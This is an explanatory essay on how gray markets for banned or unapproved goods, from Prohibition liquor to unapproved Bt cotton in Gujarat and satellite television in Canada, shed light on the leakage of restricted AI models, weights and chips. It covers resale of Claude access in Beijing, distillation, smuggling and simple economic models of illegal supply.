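# What gray markets for banned high-demand technologies predict about the spread of restricted AI

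## What a gray market is, and what counts as restricted AI

A gray market is trade outside approved channels in a good that is unapproved, restricted or not meant for the buyer. It tends to appear where many people want a technology that the law forbids or that no regulator has cleared, and it is often open and widely tolerated. Gray markets have supplied seeds, medicines, pesticides and satellite television, and they now supply access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

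In 2022, 30 farmers in Katnera, a village in Madhya Pradesh, India, each bought three to five packets of cotton seed sold as Killer. The packets arrived by bus, and local middlemen took them to farmers' houses or isolated meeting points. Each packet cost about 1,500 rupees and came without a receipt. Ambika Subash, a doctoral student in economics, surveyed more than 80 farm households in the district for Down To Earth's *Silent spread* (2025). She found that everyone she asked knew such seed was probably illegal, and nearly half had bought it anyway.

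About six tenants of one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, although the American companies that make them, Anthropic and OpenAI, forbid their use in China. Customers pay in yuan through an ordinary phone app, and the resellers forward each request through an account registered abroad, as Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) describe in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*.

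### Gray and black

A black market is trade in goods whose sale is plainly criminal, and it is usually hidden. Gray and black markets differ by degree. A committee of Canada's House of Commons tried to draw a sharp line between them in the early 2000s, when hundreds of thousands of Canadian homes were watching American satellite television that no one had a licence to sell them. The HERI Committee's *The Black and Grey Satellite Market* describes a gray market in which a dealer gave the customer a false US mailing address and opened a real account with the American broadcaster, and the customer paid full price. In the black market, the customer used a cloned access card and paid the broadcaster nothing.

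Lower courts in Canada disagreed about whether the paid subscriptions were legal until April 2002, when the Supreme Court held that they too were illegal. People still called the trade gray, with some reason, because dealers operated openly. They took out full-page advertisements in community newspapers and sold dishes in church basements after Sunday mass.

The Beijing trade has been called both a black market and a gray market. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman use "black market" in their title, while The Information covered the same office building in *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Either label is defensible, because the sellers advertise openly and most of what they do resembles ordinary retail, but some of the accounts behind the service come from stolen or fraudulent credit cards. Qian (2026), who reports the card fraud in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*,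 could not establish how many accounts it involves.

### Four kinds of restriction

An outright ban forbids a good to everyone in a country, usually because the government has judged it harmful, as with a pesticide that poisons farm workers. Few AI models have been banned outright so far, though Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that by September 2026 the White House was considering a ban on business use of Chinese models.

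Non-approval is a weaker restriction. A good is illegal to sell because no regulator has cleared it yet, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The seed in Katnera is an example. According to its packets, the cotton survives the weedkiller glyphosate, and an application to sell such cotton in India has been pending since 2021. China applies the same kind of rule to AI. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a model cannot legally operate there without state registration.

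An export restriction leaves a good legal at home but bars some or all foreigners from obtaining it. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it went further and required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used of the two did not return until July 1.

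The remaining kind of restriction is a seller's refusal to make a sale, even when no law forbids it. Camera makers, for example, have long wanted customers in each country to buy from that country's dealers. One of the earliest commercial meanings of "gray market" was the trade of importers who undercut those dealers. Anthropic's restriction is stricter. Since September 2025, it has refused to serve any firm that is more than half owned by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, wherever the firm operates.

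One good can fall under several of these kinds of restriction at once. Anthropic refuses to serve the customers in Haidian, and Chinese rules separately ban AI services that have not gone through filing and a security assessment. Qian judges that only Anthropic is trying hard to stop the trade, while the Chinese government is "not today especially motivated" to do so. The kind of restriction is therefore a first clue to who will try to enforce it. It probably also affects how buyers feel about breaking it. A farmer waiting on a slow regulator, for example, can tell himself that nobody has found the seed dangerous.

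### Models, weights and computing power

A model counts as restricted AI if the law or its developer keeps some people from getting its weights, using it, or getting the hardware it needs. Each of these can be restricted separately.

A model like those behind Claude or ChatGPT turns text into numbers, combines them with a huge store of other numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for each piece of text that might come next. During training, the developer runs this calculation over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. The weights therefore capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it.

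The weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the file.

Most people who use AI have hosted access and never hold the model's weights. The model runs on its provider's computers, and the user sends text and receives text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) stresses that users can see little of what happens in between, which may involve several models and processing before and after them. The provider can refuse a request, record it, swap the model or close the account. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable worldwide in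 June 2026 because the models ran on computers it controlled.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, has published the weights for anyone to download. The same paper's definition also requires the developer to release the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a full account of the model's design, and code to run it. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, while Claude and ChatGPT are closed. In January 2025, a US rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

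Both arrangements need computing power, and the largest models need a great deal of it. A disk can store 2.8 terabytes of weights cheaply, but to answer at a useful speed the computer must keep them in the fast memory of specialised chips, and no single chip has nearly enough. Hosted users rent the provider's chips through the price of each answer, while someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights must also find the chips. Many small models, however, run on a laptop.

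Having too few chips also lowers the quality of a model's answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now get better results on hard problems by letting a model compute for longer before it gives its final answer. Someone with stolen weights and a tenth of the developer's chips could run the same model, but would have to accept fewer answers or worse ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. This makes hardware a plausible chokepoint, meaning a stage of supply that few parties control and that is hard to replace.

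### Four routes past a restriction

Leakage is any route by which people obtain a restricted good, or its equivalent, despite a restriction meant to exclude them. Equivalents matter for AI because a buyer who cannot get one model may accept another that does the same work.

One way to get such an equivalent is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Distillation requires only hosted access, so a company can lose part of the value of its weights even if nobody steals them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of what Anthropic called the largest known distillation campaign against its models.

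| Route | Historical instance | AI instance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it | Encryption software in the 1990s | Weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023 and which soon appeared online |
| Someone makes it again from knowledge | European and Chinese satellite navigation, built to avoid relying on America's GPS | Distillation of Claude, as alleged against Alibaba |
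| Someone smuggles it | Genetically modified soybean seed in Brazil | Advanced chips in China |
| Someone with access resells it | American satellite television in Canada | Claude and ChatGPT in Beijing |

The routes require very different resources. Copying costs almost nothing once the first copy is out. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic publication and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building rivals to GPS, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but the United States cannot now take those systems away.

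Smugglers must obtain and move more goods for every shipment. Smuggling often starts as diversion, in which someone moves a legally made good to a buyer or country not permitted to have it. The Japan Times (2024) found vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offering restricted AI chips as an open secret, one of them with delivery in two weeks, but they needed another chip for each new customer. Resellers of hosted access are even more exposed, because they depend on the provider to keep supplying the service, and the provider can close the account.

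In AI, one route can also help another. A copied set of weights is more useful to someone with smuggled chips, and a reseller who logs the model answers passing through their service has material for distillation. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers sell such logs, though she could not verify how common this is. Some cases fit more than one category in the table. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions Chinese developers who remotely use hardware in other countries, which gives them computing power without bringing the chips across a border.

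### Five questions to ask of any leak

Almost every restriction on a wanted good leaks somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how much leaks, how soon, to whom, in what quality, and whether the restriction still serves its purpose. Asking only whether it leaks would treat a single stolen copy the same as a seed planted in a quarter of a country's cotton fields.

The share of a restricted technology that leaks depends heavily on the denominator. In southwestern Ontario in 2002, a survey for Canada's cable companies classed 22 to 28 percent of homes with satellite television as possibly unauthorized because they could not or would not name their provider. That was about 5 percent of all homes in the region. Both figures are fair, but the cable companies were losing customers to unauthorized satellite television and had an interest in a high estimate. Estimates of illegal cotton seed in India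 need similar care. Jha (2026), in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*, reports a study that found unapproved herbicide-tolerant plants on 24 to 30 percent of the cotton area in 2025–26. Two associations of legal seed sellers supported the study.

A restriction may be intended only to delay access. Canadian viewers received American television at the same time as Americans did, so that rule caused no delay. For AI, the delay is usually measured by the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts at only several months. A delay of a few months may be useful if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it does little good if nobody acts in that time.

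The Beijing resellers' customers include students, professors, hobbyists and office programmers as well as companies. Whether that is reassuring depends on whom Anthropic most wanted to keep out. A leak that reaches a million hobbyists but no weapons laboratory is a different event from a far smaller leak that reaches only weapons laboratories.

Quality is easy to overlook because leaked goods usually carry the name of the original. Farmers in Gujarat who saved seed from illegal hybrid cotton got less vigorous plants with weaker pest resistance (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India*, 2011). Resold AI can also be worse than the original. Qian describes an audit of 17 resale services in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for the genuine service. The auditors found that resellers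 often substituted other models.

Equivalents can also fall short. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which is running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so on an average of 20 of the 41. A model that is several months behind on general measures can therefore be much further behind on the ability that prompted the restriction.

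The hardest question is whether the restriction still serves its purpose, and the other four matter mainly because they bear on it. Canada licensed its own satellite companies to keep Canadian programs in Canadian homes. The gray market did real damage to that aim. One industry witness told the HERI Committee that some 600,000 households now had little or no exposure to Canadian programs. If the aim had been only to ensure that American broadcasters got paid, the gray subscriptions would have done no harm, because those customers paid in full.

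AI restrictions have mixed aims too, and some of those aims tolerate more leakage than others. A chip control meant to keep another country's laboratories behind can still work despite a lot of petty smuggling, as long as the total is small compared with what those laboratories need. A refusal meant to keep criminals from getting a tool for breaking into computers tolerates much less leakage, because a few successful buyers may be enough to defeat its purpose. Resale also weakens safeguards that depend on the provider knowing its users, because when a request arrives through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and can't directly see who typed the request.

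## Why bans on wanted goods create markets, and how large the markets get

A ban usually leaves much of the demand for a good in place. Someone will supply the good illegally if they can deliver it at a price buyers will still pay given the risks. A simple model of one buyer and one seller shows what that price has to cover.

### A buyer and a seller

Let v be what the good is worth to the buyer if it works, and q the chance that the illegal version does work. Let p be its price and f the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught. Finally, let s be what the buyer would gain from the best legal option after paying for it. The buyer takes the illegal version when

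q × v − p − f > s

If no legal option is worth having, s is zero. A buyer's dislike of breaking the law can count as part of f.

The seller pays c to make or obtain each unit and a to keep the business hidden. Let l be the expected loss to enforcement, spread over the units that get through. The seller enters when

p ≥ c + a + l

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, calculate the price of an illegal good in the same way. They include some costs that are easy to overlook. Illegal sellers cannot ask a court to enforce a contract, for instance, and they often choose inefficient methods of production and transport because these are harder for the police to watch.

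Suppose a seller spends $8 to make each unit and $2 to hide it. The police seize one of every five units and fine the seller $30. Five units then cost the seller $80 including the fine, so the seller must charge $20 for each of the remaining four to break even. Seizures and fines therefore add $10 per unit sold (l) to the $10 spent making and hiding it. Competition between sellers keeps the price close to $20.

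Suppose a buyer values the good at $50 if it works and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will. It is then worth $40 to him on average. After the $20 price and an expected penalty of $2 (say, a 1 percent chance of a $200 fine), he is left with $18. If the best legal option would leave him with $10, he buys the illegal one.

Any one of three changes would lead the buyer to choose a legal option instead. Enforcement could push the price above $28, which would require raising the seller's expected losses from $10 to more than $18. A legal option could offer him more than $18, which would require no extra policing. The chance that the banned good works could also fall below 64 percent. The formula treats a failed good as merely worthless, which understates the possible harm in some gray markets. Bootleg liquor in the 1920s sometimes killed the drinker, and a careful buyer would subtract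 that risk as well.

The values of v and s vary among buyers. A market can exist as long as some buyer's q × v − f − s is larger than the seller's c + a + l, and its size depends on how many such buyers there are and how much each of them buys. To eliminate the market, a government has to make the trade unattractive even to the keenest buyer and the seller with the lowest costs, which is much harder than making it unattractive to most people.

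### With and without a legal version

If nobody may sell the good legally, its illegal price must exceed the cost of production, because sellers also have to cover the cost of hiding and their losses. In the example, a good that costs $8 to make sells for $20. The *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, called the price of liquor a "fair index" of how well enforcement was working in each place.

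A government can raise the price in this type of market by pursuing sellers, or reduce demand by improving legal substitutes. If the good is merely unapproved, the government can also finish reviewing it. Approval removes a and l at once, and lawful sellers, who can advertise and go to court, should then be able to undercut the illegal ones.

A different type of market forms when a legal version exists but is expensive or closed to the buyer. The legal price then often includes a charge on top of the production cost, such as a tax, a royalty or a high profit margin. An illegal seller who avoids that charge can sell below the legal price if the saving exceeds a + l. Illegal cotton seed in Gujarat cost less than approved seed, and resellers in China offer access to Claude at a discount.

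Becker and colleagues make this case for a tax. Suppose the government in the example legalises the good, taxes it, and keeps up its threats against untaxed sellers. Untaxed sellers must still charge $20 a unit, while legal sellers must charge $8 plus the tax, so legal sellers can undercut them at any tax below $12. At a tax of $15, the legal price is $23 and the underground trade returns. A tax just under $12 keeps consumption about as low as the ban did, but the money goes to the treasury instead of being lost to hiding, seizures and fines. The comparison assumes that legalisation itself does not make many more people want the good.

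The authorities therefore need only keep the illegal version less attractive than the legal one, without having to shut down every seller. Cutting the legal price helps as much as a raid does. A low gray-market price is also weaker evidence of lax policing in this type of market, since it may reflect how far the legal price exceeds cost.

Opening a legal supply is a good remedy for a gray market when buyers were excluded as a side effect of a price or a slow approval, but it defeats the restriction when excluding them was the aim. Canada could have ended its satellite gray market by licensing the American companies, but only by giving up on protecting Canadian programs. Anthropic could likewise take most of the Beijing resellers' business by opening its service to China, but that would end the restriction it was trying to protect.

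### When tougher enforcement raises spending

Suppose enforcement does raise the price. Whether the illegal trade then takes in more money or less depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. Becker and colleagues show that for small changes

percentage change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in price

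The elasticity is negative, because people buy less at a higher price. If it lies between 0 and −1, the expression in brackets is positive and spending rises even as consumption falls. Estimates for illegal drugs vary widely but centre on about −0.5. The table applies this to an invented market that starts with 1,000 units sold at $20 each.

| Case | Price | Units sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
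| Starting point | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Tougher on sellers, elasticity −0.5 | $22 | 950 | $20,900 |
| Tougher on sellers, elasticity −1.5 | $22 | 850 | $18,700 |
| New penalty on buyers worth $2 a unit, elasticity −0.5 | $20 | 950 | $19,000 |

When demand responds only weakly to price, tougher enforcement removes 50 units from the market and raises sellers' total revenue by $900. Under competition sellers earn no excess profit on average, so the extra money pays for extra effort in making, hiding, moving and replacing the good. Individual sellers can still do very well if they escape the police altogether. In the earlier example, such a seller clears $10 on every unit. If the fine rises from $30 to $50, the price must rise to $25, and the same seller clears $15. Becker and colleagues think these profits help explain why drug traffickers can afford to corrupt officials.

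The result requires many competing sellers and a constant cost of supplying one more unit as the market grows or shrinks. A monopolist would already have raised its price to the point where further increases lose revenue, so higher costs would reduce its revenue. Enforcement must also fall on suppliers. A penalty on buyers discourages them from buying without adding to anyone's income, as the last row of the table illustrates.

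Becker and colleagues conclude that when the elasticity of demand for a drug is −0.5, suppressing it is worthwhile only if its harm to others is more than twice its value to users, even if policing costs the government nothing. Whether this applies to restricted technologies in general depends largely on whether their elasticity is close to −0.5. Heroin users have few substitutes, but demand for a good with a close legal substitute should be more elastic, and enforcement can then reduce both use and revenue. Demand for one particular AI model is probably elastic in this sense, because a customer cut off from Claude can turn to an open-weight model. Demand for the most capable AI may be much less elastic among people with tasks that nothing else can do.

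### Alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

National Prohibition is a good test of the model because the ban was severe and aimed at suppliers. From January 1920 to December 1933, the Eighteenth Amendment outlawed making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. Drinking remained legal under federal law, and people could keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests, so f was small for most buyers.

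Prohibition destroyed the legal industry. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, which defends the ban's record on public health, counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. Illegal sellers took over, and the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement found in 1931 that organised suppliers replaced illegal bars as fast as agents closed them. Lawful businesses profited too. Output of corn sugar, which has few legitimate uses and was ideal for making whisky, grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929.

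Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition, since bootleggers didn't report their sales. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated it from statistics on alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell to roughly 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to about 60 to 70 percent of that level over the next several years. It stayed almost the same just after repeal.

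The model accounts for this path fairly well. In 1920 the old producers had closed and the new ones were still learning the trade. As the new producers became better organised, a and l probably fell for each unit they sold, while drinkers learned where to buy and whom to trust. Early measurements may therefore greatly overstate a ban's success.

#### How good are the proxies?

The death rate from cirrhosis of the liver is the most common proxy for alcohol consumption. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10 to 20 percent, after allowing for other influences. The raw difference is larger, with an average of 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people during the ban and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But the rate began to fall in 1908, dropped faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low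 point by 1919, the year before the national ban took effect. Cirrhosis also develops after years of drinking, so the death rate can lag well behind consumption.

Arrests for drunkenness respond faster to changes in drinking. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, by Dills, Jacobson and Miron, uses two sets of police arrest figures, one from a group that opposed Prohibition, covering up to 599 cities, and one from a group that supported it, covering up to 301. Both sets closely tracked recorded alcohol consumption before 1920. The paper estimates that the ban cut arrests by 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect on them in 1923–25.

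That last estimate depends on how much of the decline in arrests other factors explain. Arrests in the later period were still 36 to 52 percent below their average before 1918, and the effect disappears only after adjusting for liquor taxes, the age of the population and other changes. Officers might also have made fewer arrests to show that Prohibition was succeeding, or more because it had made them stricter, and either would look the same in the figures as a change in drinking.

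Deaths from alcoholism are also a flawed measure of drinking, because the liquor became more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, which the government had ordered manufacturers to poison with large amounts of methanol. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) cites earlier estimates of 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year from poisoned alcohol. A rise in deaths might therefore reflect more dangerous liquor rather than more drinking, in which case estimates based on deaths overstate how much drinking recovered.

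Tax records from after sales became legal again provide a separate check. According to Jacks and colleagues, recorded consumption was 37 percent of its 1910 peak in 1934 and still only 58 percent in 1939. The 1934 figure is well below Miron and Zwiebel's 60 to 70 percent, partly because 1910 is an unusually high starting point. The figure probably also misses untaxed liquor that bootleggers were still selling. The Great Depression had also left people with less to spend on drink.

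Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the law caused. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) was more sceptical than he had been with Zwiebel, concluding that Prohibition had a modest effect on consumption and may even have raised it. In *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) measured more carefully which places were dry and when, and found that the prohibition laws of 1900 to 1920 significantly reduced deaths. Dills and Miron had found little effect from the state laws, but many of those laws were weak. Alabama's, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

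On balance, the evidence suggests that Prohibition reduced drinking, by a lot at first and by less later, though the final size of the reduction is very uncertain. If Miron and Zwiebel's estimates are about right, people were still drinking roughly a third less at the end of the 1920s than before the ban, even though most of the alcohol they drank came from outside legal supply. Legal sources could supply only a tiny fraction of the old output.

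#### Prices and spending

Becker's result predicts that Americans spent more on alcohol while drinking less. If consumption settled at 65 percent of its old level, total spending rose as long as the average price rose by more than about 54 percent. Jacks and colleagues put the price increase at fivefold or more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that treats Prohibition as a warning against drug bans, reports that annual spending on alcohol rose above its earlier level.

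The same analysis gives price increases of more than 700 percent for beer and 270 percent for spirits. Beer takes up more space than spirits for the same amount of alcohol, so it costs more to hide, which gave sellers and drinkers a reason to switch to whisky. A ban can thus change which version of a good people use as well as how much they use.

The price evidence is mixed, though. If a fivefold price increase cut consumption by only a third, the elasticity would be about −0.3, weaker even than the usual estimate for drugs. Miron suggests that demand may have been this unresponsive to price, or that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, which in the model is a rise in v. He also finds some support for the possibility that prices did not rise much because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply. If so, total spending may not have risen at all.

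The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement reported that wealthy people could get good whisky almost anywhere during Prohibition, while those who could not afford it drank cheap and sometimes poisonous liquor. A ban that works through price and inconvenience drives away poorer and less interested buyers first. That suited reformers who wanted less drinking overall, but it does little for a government that wants to keep an AI model from a few rich and determined buyers.

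## Unapproved Bt cotton in Gujarat

Around 2000, farmers in Gujarat, a state in western India, planted genetically modified cotton that the regulator had not yet approved. The rule they broke was milder than Prohibition, which American reformers sought because they thought alcohol harmful. Economists later surveyed these farmers and estimated the size of the gray market year by year. The market shrank without any sustained crackdown, so the case is evidence about how such markets end as well as how they begin.

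### On sale before approval

Bt cotton is named after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium whose proteins poison certain caterpillars. Scientists at the American company Monsanto put one of the bacterium's genes, cry1Ac, into cotton so that the plant makes the poison itself. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the protein binds to the caterpillar's gut wall and opens pores in the cells, which then swell and burst.

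Bt cotton's main target in India was the American bollworm, which had become resistant to every insecticide in common use there. According to Frontline's *Green signal for Bt-cotton* (2002), Bt cotton in official trials needed at most three sprays against bollworms, compared with six to ten for ordinary cotton. The crop had no effect on aphids and other sap-sucking insects.

Monsanto's Indian partner, Mahyco, got permission to import 100 grams of Bt cotton seed in March 1995. It crossed the Bt gene into Indian cotton and ran field trials from 1997. In June 2001 it asked the national regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, to approve the crop for general planting. The committee told Mahyco to repeat the trials.

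By then some farmers in Gujarat had been buying Bt cotton for about three years. Navbharat Seeds, a small firm in Ahmedabad, had registered a cotton called Navbharat 151 with the state government as a conventional hybrid. Its managing director, D.B. Desai, began selling it in 1998 and told customers that it did not need spraying. One of them recalls in Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market* that he thought Desai was "crazy".

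In the summer of 2001, bollworms destroyed whole fields in Gujarat but left Navbharat 151 alone. Mahyco's investigators tested some plants and found the Bt gene. Desai said his cotton must have picked it up accidentally from pollen in a Monsanto test plot. P.K. Ghosh, the government scientist who investigated him, called him a liar. The dates support Ghosh's view, since Mahyco's trials began only about a year before Desai started selling, which left very little time to notice a chance cross and breed a commercial hybrid from it.

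### The order to burn the crop

India granted no patents on seeds at the time, so Monsanto could not sue Desai for copying its gene. The government could still prosecute him under environmental rules from 1989, which required the committee's approval for any genetically modified crop.

According to the official account, the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), the committee ordered Gujarat's officials on October 18, 2001, to uproot the standing crop and burn it, along with any cotton and seed that farmers had already harvested. The officials were also to destroy the seed production plots and Navbharat's breeding lines. The committee promised farmers compensation but did not set the amount.

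Gujarat's environment secretary replied that the crop covered nearly 11,000 acres (nearly 4,500 hectares, the figure Frontline gives) and that farmers had already picked it twice. On October 31, after 13 days, the committee withdrew the order to burn the crop and instead told the state to buy the remaining cotton at the official support price, destroy the seeds and store the fibre. Gujarat balked at the cost of paying farmers, and the recall collapsed early in 2002. Officials maintained that they had bought much of the crop, but Frontline reported that a substantial amount of seed was already on the market.

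Meanwhile, Sharad Joshi, who led a powerful farmers' association, had rallied tens of thousands of farmers in three states. He planned to send groups of 100 women to every village that had the crop, to stop the police from touching it. He also threatened a mass planting of illegal seed if approval came late. The committee approved three of Mahyco's hybrids on March 26, 2002, one day after a farmers' rally, as Herring (2010) notes in *Epistemic brokerage in the bio-property narrative*. By then the governments of Gujarat and Maharashtra, two of the main cotton states, had agreed to let farmers grow Bt cotton.

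The illegal crop probably made it much harder for regulators to refuse approval or delay it further. Frontline called the decision "inevitable" after the events in Gujarat, and a Monsanto spokeswoman told Mother Jones that the company no longer had to demonstrate the benefit of its cotton. There is less reason to think that the illegal crop moved the date of approval by much, because Mahyco was already repeating its trials in the 2001 season, and a decision the following spring would have been normal if they went well.

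### Hybrid seed as a partial copy lock

Navbharat 151 was a hybrid, so farmers could not save its seed and replant it without loss. If they could have, the seed would have spread almost like a computer file. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing two different inbred parent lines, and the first generation grows with unusual vigour. The seeds from that crop are genetically mixed and produce less vigorous plants. When only one parent line carries the Bt gene, about a quarter of these second-generation plants lack it.

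Anyone who wanted to sell good illegal seed therefore needed the parent lines and had to cross them again every year. Cotton mostly pollinates itself, so workers must remove the male parts of each flower bud on the female line by hand and apply pollen from the other line. Ramaswami and colleagues report that this takes about ten times as much labour and five times as much capital as ordinary cotton growing.

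Gujarat had many people who could produce hybrid cotton seed. In 2003–04, the state held 26,000 of the country's roughly 55,000 acres of cotton seed plots. Seed companies there normally supply parent seed to selected growers and buy back the hybrid seed at an agreed price, so Navbharat's contract growers already knew how to produce Navbharat 151. After the government forced the company out of cotton, many of them joined a loose network of illegal producers, small seed companies and sales agents. Breeders in the network crossed the Bt parent with many different female lines. They sold the new hybrids under names such as Rakshak and Kavach, and some suited local conditions very well.

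Sellers also needed their customers' trust, since a farmer cannot tell by looking at a seed whether it carries the gene. Most illegal seed passed between people who knew each other. The growers who supplied their neighbours were often agents for the producers. They sold loose packets without a bill so that a sale would look like an exchange between farmers, which the seed laws exempted from inspection.

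The protection against copying was only partial, because second-generation seed still worked. In the 2003–04 season, second-generation seed was planted on about a fifth of the cotton area surveyed by Ramaswami and colleagues, or nearly half of the illegal area. Hardly any of the surveyed farmers had saved illegal seed from their own crop, so even the inferior copies were apparently sold.

AI weights have no such protection, since a copy performs exactly like the original. A distilled model is closer to second-generation seed, because it can perform worse than the original but still be good enough for many buyers.

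### What farmers bought

Ramaswami and colleagues interviewed 160 randomly chosen cotton growers in four districts of Gujarat in April and May 2004. Nearly three quarters grew Bt cotton. Of those, 71 percent planted only illegal seed, 13 percent only legal seed, and 16 percent both. More than half had planted Bt cotton for the first time that season. They had mostly heard about it from other farmers, friends and neighbours. Advertising and government advisers played little part.

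The averages for each type of plot suggest why the illegal seed was popular:

| Seed | Seed cost, rupees per acre | Sprays against bollworms | Yield, kg per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hybrid | 609 | 5.3 | 653 |
| Legal Bt hybrid | 1,489 | 4.2 | 999 |
| Illegal Bt, first generation | 1,148 | 3.2 | 1,148 |
| Illegal Bt, second generation | 492 | 2.7 | 734 |

First-generation illegal seed cost 23 percent less than legal seed and yielded at least as much, even though farmers who bought legal seed spent far more on fertiliser. Second-generation seed yielded about a third less than the first generation, but it still yielded 12 percent more than conventional hybrid seed and was cheaper. The drop between generations suggests that officials were wrong when they told Frontline in 2002 that Navbharat 151 was not really a hybrid and that saved seed would be just as good.

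The figures come from one season, and some of the difference may be due to the cotton that breeders put the gene into. Ramaswami and colleagues found the same yield pattern after allowing for land quality, inputs and location. The longer-term evidence is more disputed. *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (2020) compares 20 years of data and concludes that the spread of Bt cotton explains early reductions in pesticide use well but the trend in yields poorly.

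The interviewers also asked what farmers would pay. A 450-gram packet of legal seed, enough for about an acre, then cost 1,600 rupees, and 26 percent said they would buy it at that price next season. The interviewers asked the others about a random lower price between 1,000 and 1,500 rupees, and most still refused. For first-generation illegal seed, the interviewers started at a random price between 900 and 1,500 rupees and raised it to 1,600 if the farmer said yes. About 64 percent were willing to pay 1,600.

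Ramaswami and colleagues estimate from these answers that farmers would pay an average of 778 rupees for a legal packet and 3,050 for an illegal one. The estimate for illegal seed is uncertain. No farmer was asked about a price above 1,600 rupees, so anything higher depends on an assumption about how values vary among farmers. Some farmers may also have recognised 1,600 rupees as the price of legal seed and answered as if they had been asked which seed was better. Using only the first answer lowers the estimate to 1,975 rupees, which is still far above the value farmers put on legal seed. The raw answers also suggest that farmers valued illegal seed more.

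The illegal seed cost less than the legal seed and was at least as likely to work, and buyers faced almost no penalty. Few gray markets offer such good terms. The illegal seed compared so well partly because the legal alternatives were poor. Farmers reported that only one of the three approved hybrids performed well.

Illegal seed could have been cheaper, though. Adding the Bt gene does not raise the cost of producing hybrid seed, yet illegal sellers charged nearly twice the price of conventional hybrids. Ramaswami and colleagues infer that the sellers had market power because few people held the parent lines or had the trust of enough customers. Part of the markup may also have compensated sellers for the risk of a raid.

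### Why the illegal share fell

The legal areas below come from a body that promotes agricultural biotechnology. Ramaswami and colleagues estimated the illegal areas from reports by seed companies, trade publications and newspapers, so those figures are rough. The last column is the illegal area divided by the total.

| Year | Legal Bt cotton, million hectares | Illegal Bt cotton, million hectares | Illegal share |
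|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 2008 | 7.6 | no estimate | – |

A second figure for 2005 comes from Navbharat, which told Herring that 5.2 million packets of illegal seed had been sold, enough for about 2.1 million hectares. For 2008–09, Herring cites an estimate of about 2 million acres (0.8 million hectares) of illegal seed, which would be roughly a tenth of all Bt cotton.

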